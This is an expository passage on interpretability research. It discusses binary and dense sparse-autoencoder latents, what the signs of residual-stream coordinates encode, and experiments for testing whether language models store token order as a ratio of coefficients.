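Quirke and colleagues trained an autoencoder whose latents take only two values, rather than binarising a finished one. They did this because many latents have a clear meaning only at high activation. One latent they examined in an ordinary autoencoder responded to Python docstrings at its higher values and to a wide range of other text at its lower ones.

In SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, binary latents were on average at least as easy to interpret as ordinary ones, but substituting the binary reconstruction raised the model's loss more. Some binary latents also became active extremely often. The most frequent was active on over half of all tokens and had no clear meaning, while no ordinary latent was active on more than 10 per cent. When interpretability scores were weighted by frequency, binary latents often scored worse than ordinary ones. Quirke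 and colleagues suspect that the information in low activation values had moved into these frequent latents, and that some mixing of meanings may be impossible to remove. They also note that some concepts are better expressed as continuous values, which would explain part of the increase in loss without any mixing of unrelated meanings.

A binary code can store order if it has enough latents. Give each token one latent that adds 0.3·v_x whenever x is present and another that adds a further 0.4·v_x when x is first. The sum for "x, then y" is

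0.3·v_x + 0.4·v_x + 0.3·v_y = 0.7·v_x + 0.3·v_y

which is exactly the original vector, and the list of active latents now includes the order. This takes twice as many latents, in parallel pairs of different lengths. Binary values also need not raise the reconstruction error. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference from its baselines, using a different training objective that discourages frequent activation.

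*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* applied binarisation to the model itself, restricting each node in a circuit to two learned values. Many circuits could still do their tasks. Some nodes could not be reduced to two values but still had clear meanings. One took three values, for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list.

### Signs of coordinates and sizes of coefficients

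Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, argue that the signs of a residual stream's coordinates carry its content and their magnitudes carry its strength. In four language models, they replaced every coordinate of the final vector with its sign, +1 or −1. This preserved 56 to 94 per cent of top-5 next-token accuracy, while shuffling the signs between coordinates reduced that accuracy to zero.

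They also retrained the toy autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues, with 16 or 17 features sharing five dimensions and 41 or 46 sharing 20. Using only the signs of the coordinates, they detected 88 to 100 per cent of the represented features, as many as by projecting onto each feature's own direction. But when they kept each coordinate's sign and replaced its magnitude with the vector's average, the decoder retained only 44 to 70 per cent of the variance it had explained before. So in superposition, signs can be enough to determine which features are active but not how strongly.

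This doesn't rule out a ratio code, because the sign of a coordinate is not the same thing as the presence of a feature. Suppose h = 0.7v_x + 0.3v_y, where every entry of v_x and v_y is 1/√m or −1/√m. Wherever the two vectors disagree, the larger coefficient decides the sign of h. The signs of h therefore match those of v_x everywhere, so they identify the first token perfectly but do not depend on the second.

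With normally distributed entries, the signs of h agree with the first token's on about 87 per cent of coordinates, with the second's on 63 per cent and with an absent token's on 50 per cent. With enough dimensions, ranking tokens by this agreement would recover both the pair and its order. With 100 tokens in 64 dimensions, some absent token would often match better than the second one by chance, but this would rarely happen in 256 dimensions. Keeping only the sign of each coordinate therefore still preserves the relative sizes of the coefficients, so the success of signs in language models is not evidence against ratio codes.

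### Latents that are active much of the time

Sparse autoencoders are trained to use few latents on each input, so a latent that is active on 64 per cent of inputs looks suspicious. Researchers call latents dense if they activate on more than about 10 per cent of tokens, and some have regarded them as a by-product of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the model's activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left, which learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, the new autoencoder learned dense latents again. The training procedure alone therefore does not produce them.

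Most of the densest latents came in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation cannot be negative, so an autoencoder needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. The sign depends on which latent is active, and the magnitude is that latent's activation, so recording only whether each latent is on or off would keep the sign but lose the magnitude.

Some dense latents track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text. Others seem to represent whichever topic is current. Steering with these topic latents moved the model's text towards a topic from the same passage. A judge found at most 5 per cent of the results unclear when comparing them with examples from the same passage, but 53 to 80 per cent unclear when comparing them with examples from other passages.

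One pair affects how confident the model is. It lies along directions that barely change the logits, and removing it made the predictions more certain. The effect was much smaller when Sun and colleagues held the normalisation layer's scaling fixed, which suggests that the pair works by making the stream longer, so its effect depends on its size and hardly at all on its direction. For example, a perpendicular component as long as the rest of the stream makes normalisation shrink everything else by a factor of 1.41. A logit gap of 2 between two tokens then falls to 1.41, and the odds fall from 7.4 to 4.1.

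Filtering out dense latents before looking for order would have discarded the graded latent. But dense latents aren't always meaningful, since the most frequent binary latents of Quirke and colleagues were uninterpretable.

### Testing whether magnitude matters

Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature. Each needs its own evidence, and here each could apply to the claim that a model stores order in a ratio:

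| Claim | What it asserts | Test for a ratio code |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | The vector carries some information about the feature | Predict order from activation values, then from on/off values |
| Accessibility | A stated kind of decoder recovers it to a set accuracy | Compare linear and nonlinear probes on unseen pairs |
| Identification | The method finds the true directions | Compare learned directions with the known token directions |
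| Functional substitution | The model behaves the same with a reconstruction in place of the vector | Binarise the values and measure the loss |
| Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | Rescale a latent, swap two coefficients |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation predicts cases it was not fitted to | Predict the output for new coefficients |

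Reaching a higher level does not always mean reaching the ones below it. The autoencoder in *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* achieved substitution without identification, because it preserved the model's accuracy but did not cleanly recover the entity and the relation.

A researcher binarising the latents should replace each active value with that latent's average active value, since setting it to 1 would also change the scale. They should then compare the loss with that of the ordinary reconstruction, which has some error of its own. In the ideal ratio code, the model would still favour the right two tokens but split its probability evenly between them, so its loss on the first answer would be at least 0.69 nats. If binarising leaves the loss unchanged, on/off values are an adequate substitute on that task. An increase is harder to interpret, because an equal mixture of two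 tokens may never have occurred in training. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes a stricter standard, under which any two values that supposedly mean the same thing should be interchangeable. A researcher can test this by copying in active values from other inputs.

Rescaling a single latent tests whether its value affects the output. The rescaling should start at the original value and change it gradually, because a sudden large increase could disrupt the model without revealing anything about order.

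Swapping the two coefficients is a more precise test, because it produces the vector the model would normally write for the other order:

h′ = h + (a − b)(v_y − v_x)

If the coefficients encode the order, the output should reverse for nearly every pair, rather than for at most half of them. Any pairs that don't reverse would show where the explanation is incomplete.

Both interventions need a control of the same size, because any large enough change can alter an output. With perpendicular tokens and weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the swap moves h by 0.57. A random change of that length in 64 dimensions typically shifts the gap between the two readings by 0.1. Reversing their order takes a shift of 0.4, so random changes should almost never do it. But random directions are a weak control, because a trained model may be insensitive to most of them. A change of the same length along the difference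 between two tokens outside the pair would be a stricter control.

By these standards, the graded-latents study provides evidence for representation and partial evidence for causal deployment. Rescaling changed the outputs, but this result does not show the pathway involved. Establishing faithfulness would require predictions made in advance. For example, if a model uses only the ratio, multiplying both coefficients by the same factor should leave the answer unchanged, and gradually moving weight from x to y should change the answer at the point where the two coefficients are equal.

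One of the weight-sparse transformers, trained on Python code, has to decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an open-bracket signal over all previous tokens and writes the result to one coordinate of the residual stream, whose size encodes the nesting depth. A later head applies a threshold to this value. Two open brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, the same as one bracket among 20. The researchers predicted from this that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones. It did, even with the rest of the network restored, and ordinary transformers of similar ability made the same mistake.
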